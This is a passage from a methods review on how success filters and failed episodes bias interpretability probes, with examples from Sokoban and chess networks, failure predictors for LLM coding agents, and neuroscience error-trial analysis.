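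Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested their probes on much harder puzzles in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their network solved 99.3 percent of the ordinary test puzzles but only 76.6 percent of the medium ones. They fitted the probes on a set harder than either, and dropped the first five steps of each episode because the plan is still forming then.

A label that is still defined after a failure can distort a probe's results. Once a wrong push has made a Sokoban puzzle unsolvable and the network detects this, the agent walks in circles until the time limit of 120 steps. No box moves again during those steps, so a probe for box pushes can be correct by always predicting "never". These steps can also make up a large share of the data. If an agent solves 77 of 100 puzzles in 40 steps each and runs out of time in the other 23, the failures provide 2,760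 of the 5,840 saved states, or 47 percent. Researchers can limit this by weighting every puzzle equally, or by scoring the steps before and after the wrong push separately. When Taufeeque and colleagues counted how often the agent paces back and forth, they similarly excluded any pacing after the agent had placed its last box, because the count would otherwise have depended mainly on the time limit.

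These labels record what the agent did, whether or not it was a good idea, so a high probe score doesn't mean the agent plans well. Taufeeque and colleagues also probed a network without recurrent memory on a sample of medium puzzles, only 59.9 percent of which it solved. The probe still predicted the network's future box pushes with an F1 score of 84.5 percent, close to the 86.4 percent for the recurrent network on hard puzzles.

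Taufeeque and colleagues compared the recurrent network's failures with its successes on the same puzzles. The network solved more puzzles when they made it wait six steps before its first move. On the puzzles it solved only with this wait, it otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. The plan that the probe read out also became longer and more accurate during the wait. The researchers are moderately confident that waiting helps because the network otherwise acts on an unfinished plan and makes the puzzle impossible to solve.

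### Chess puzzles that the network solved

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone, which processes a position once and gives a probability for every legal move. They wanted to know whether it considers future moves internally or relies on rules of thumb about the current position.

They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess. Each has one winning first move and a known best line of play, in which the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again. They discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough for those. Then they discarded the puzzles that Leela itself got wrong. They argued that if Leela misses the best line, there is no reason to expect that line in its internal state,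 and if it was following some other line, they would not know which one to look for. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 percent. Most of the others were discarded because the weaker version could solve them.

In these puzzles, a simple probe predicted the player's second move (the third move of the line) with 92 percent accuracy. Jenner and colleagues also replaced the activations on one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered position. At one layer, doing this to the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Among the squares that were not obviously involved, the most influential had an average effect of 0.55.

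The filter suits the paper's claim that Leela looks ahead in some positions. The paper explicitly does not claim that it does so in every position, and the sample could not show how often it does. The filter also changed the mix of puzzles. In 83 percent of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. In the full collection, the figure was 47 percent. The effects were stronger in puzzles where both moves land on the same square, so the averages would probably be smaller for a sample with the original mix.

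In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) divided the same puzzles by which moves land on the same square. One attention head, a component that carries information between squares, had the largest effect when the opponent captured on the first move's square and the third move went elsewhere. It mattered less for other patterns, and for two of them no single head had a strong effect. Some heads also behaved differently when checkmate was near. An average over the whole sample therefore depends on the mix of puzzles, which the success filter helped determine.

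A sample of solved puzzles also can't show that looking ahead distinguishes the puzzles Leela solves from the ones it fails, because the sample contains no failures.

### Chess puzzles that the network got wrong

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same network's failures in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They found a way to read out the move the network would choose if it stopped after any given layer. In many puzzles, the winning move was the top choice at some middle layer but not at the final layer. They call these puzzles "forgotten". Using Jenner and colleagues' tests of difficulty, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

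They then repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The probe predicted the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the difference comes from the puzzles themselves. The square of the third move again had an unusually large effect on the odds of the correct first move. So did a single attention head link that carries information from that square to the square of the first move. In 61.6 percent of the forgotten puzzles, cutting this link changed the odds more than cutting all 4,095 other links in the head.

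Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the network had computed the winning line and then discarded it. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3 percent the network played a quiet move instead of the winning one. They suspect a preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. To test this, they shifted the activations near the end of the network so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. They had chosen the direction and strength of the shift using other positions, and it recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

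Jenner and colleagues filtered out the puzzles that Leela got wrong because they saw no reason to look for the best line in them, yet it was there in thousands of them. Their filter was still reasonable, because if they had found nothing in a failed puzzle, they couldn't have interpreted that result. But anyone who took their results to mean that Leela fails when it doesn't look ahead would have been wrong about these puzzles.

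The forgotten puzzles are also a selected group. The winning move had to appear at a middle layer, and the network had to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 percent once the earlier ones were on the board. Results from a more general set of 10,000 puzzles suggest how much this leaves out. The network failed about 1,140 of them. Shifting the activations solved 62.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4 percent of the puzzles that no layer had solved, 519 in total. These figures imply that roughly 450 of the failures were forgotten puzzles and 690 were not. In most failures, then, no layer ranked the winning move first, and the experiments don't show whether the network looked ahead in those. The shift solved about a third of them, so it must do more than restore solutions that the network had already found. It also caused 129 new failures.

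### Success as the label

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied probes that predict whether a language-model agent will fail. Developers would like to stop a run early if it is going to fail. Published predictors rank failed runs above successful ones with reported AUCs of 0.85 to 0.94.

A predictor can reach a high AUC without learning anything about the run, because some tasks are harder than others. The paper gives the example of two bugs in Django, a web framework. The agent fixed one of them in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. Suppose a predictor scores every attempt by its task's failure rate. Of the 100 possible pairs of a failed and a successful attempt, it ranks 81 correctly, gets one wrong and ties on 18, which count half, so its AUC is 0.90. If we compare only attempts at the same bug, every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

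With many tasks, the problem gets worse. The AUC over all runs is

A_pooled = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_cross

where w is the share of pairs in which the same model attempts the same task. In the Django example w is 18 percent. In the paper's main datasets it was below 0.07 percent, so the pooled score says almost nothing about whether a predictor can tell a good attempt from a bad one. The table gives results for about 80,000 runs by three Llama models on software tasks. The predictor uses only observable features of each run, such as the length of messages and the number of errors.

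| What the predictor sees | Pooled AUC | AUC within a task |
|---|---|---|
| Only how often the model fails that task | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The later rows cover fewer runs because more than half had ended before the twentieth turn. Runs that last longer might be easier to predict, so the researchers repeated the test on a fixed group of 63,657 runs that all lasted at least ten turns. The AUC within a task still rose, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

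They tested whether the models' internal states contain more information, using two open models that had each attempted 500 software tasks ten times. They saved the state at the last token after one, three, five and ten turns, and fitted linear probes at four layers. The average AUC within a task was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. Only one combination of layer and turn gave an AUC significantly above chance (0.551) after correction for the number of tests.

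Near-chance scores are convincing only if the method could have found an effect. When the researchers gave the probe a feature that encoded the outcome, its AUC was 1.000, and with noise or shuffled labels it stayed near chance. Probes could also identify the software project almost perfectly from the agent's states and predict how long the run had been. For one of the models, the researchers calculated that they would probably have detected an AUC of 0.554 or more within a task. They could have missed an AUC of 0.53, so they describe the early signal as weak rather than absent. Earlier work had reported that probes can predict failure from the first round of interaction, but these results suggest that such probes may mostly detect task difficulty.

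Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task requires at least one of each, so the scores don't cover tasks that a model always or never solves. The usable tasks made up 41 percent of the total for one model and 35 percent for the other. For the first model, the researchers also left out runs of more than 16,000 tokens because of memory limits, which reduced its usable tasks from 203 to 142.

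Some earlier studies took their reading at a fixed fraction of each run's length, such as a quarter of the way through. This can't be done while a run is in progress, and the timing of the reading reveals how long the run will be. One published predictor had an AUC of 0.63 at the quarter mark but 0.57 after a fixed number of turns, and the final length alone gave 0.61. Reading a maze agent's memory halfway through every episode would be the same mistake, because episodes in which the agent gets lost usually run to the time limit.

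Comparing a probe's scores on completed and failed episodes can also mislead, because the failed episodes may be harder. If the maze probe scores worse in episodes where the agent got lost, the agent may have got lost because it had forgotten the door. Alternatively, some mazes may be so winding that the agent both forgets the door and gets lost for other reasons. Running the agent ten times in each maze and comparing successes and failures in the same maze would help to separate these explanations.

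### Using errors to test whether a code guides behaviour

Neuroscientists use failures to investigate whether an animal acts on the information they decode from its brain. Suppose a mouse has to lick left after a low tone and right after a high one. When it answers correctly, the tone and the action always go together, so a decoder that predicts one also predicts the other. When it makes a mistake, the two no longer match. In *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception by Combining Statistics, Intervention, and Behavior*, Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) argue that such trials help to identify activity that both carries information about the stimulus and informs the choice. If the decoder reads "high" when the mouse licks right after a low tone, the activity probably contributed to the mistake. If the decoder still reads "low", the mouse's brain had the information but the mouse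 did not act on it.

The same test works for an agent. Suppose a maze agent has to return to a door and goes to the wrong wall 20 times. If in 16 of these cases a probe on its memory decodes the wall the agent went to, the memory was wrong as well as the behaviour. If in 16 cases the probe decodes the correct wall, the memory was right and a later step failed, which is the pattern Sandmann and colleagues found in forgotten chess puzzles.

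A simpler explanation of the first result is that the probe may have learned to read the agent's next action instead of its memory of the door. Such a probe would agree with every mistake, so the test has to allow for this possibility. It is especially likely if the probe was trained only on successful episodes, because the agent always goes to the correct door in those episodes. Applying the probe well before the agent chooses a direction reduces the risk. Panzeri and colleagues recommend combining this kind of analysis with interventions on the activity.

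*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026) applies similar reasoning to maps decoded from GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grids of up to 15 by 15 cells. The researchers compared each move with the best moves on the decoded map and found that, on average, 82.5 percent were optimal. Of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid, 57.9 percent were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of the mistakes came from an imprecise internal map, not from the model ceasing to pursue the goal.

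The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages suggest. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so many moves would be right by chance even on a badly wrong map. Checking the moves against maps decoded from other episodes on grids of the same size would provide the missing baseline. On the largest grids, 60.1 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, but 61.1 percent of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid. Overall, the decoded map predicted 78.5 percent of the agent's moves and the real grid predicted 78.7 percent. The decoded map therefore explained the agent's moves no better than the real grid did.

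The researchers suggest that the probe forces a vague representation into a single position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. Their explanation may be right, but allowing more candidates also makes more moves count as optimal.

They also intervened by moving the agent or the goal and patching activations from the altered grid into the original run, or the other way round. Patching all the layers together changed the model's move, but patching a single layer never did in 456 attempts, including attempts at the positions that the probes read. They kept only cases in which the model had chosen well on both grids, so that poor play would not confuse the results. This is another success filter, so the intervention did not test the mistakes that the decoded maps are supposed to explain.

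### Reporting failed episodes

Researchers should apply the same episode filter to the real probe and all its controls, in both training and testing. They should report how many episodes the filter removed and why, and give the agent's own score on the episodes that remain. If more than a few percent of episodes are missing, worst-case bounds will show whether the result could change sign.

Where failed episodes have labels, researchers should report the probe's score on them separately. Wijmans and colleagues could do this with their map decoder, because every building has a floor plan whether or not the agent reaches its target. At a failure rate of 5 percent, about 250 of the decoder's 5,000 test episodes would be failures. If the decoded maps were as accurate in failed episodes as in successful ones, a poor map would be an unlikely cause of the failures. If the maps were less accurate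 in failed episodes, the researchers would need to compare successes and failures in the same building before attributing the failures to the agent's memory.
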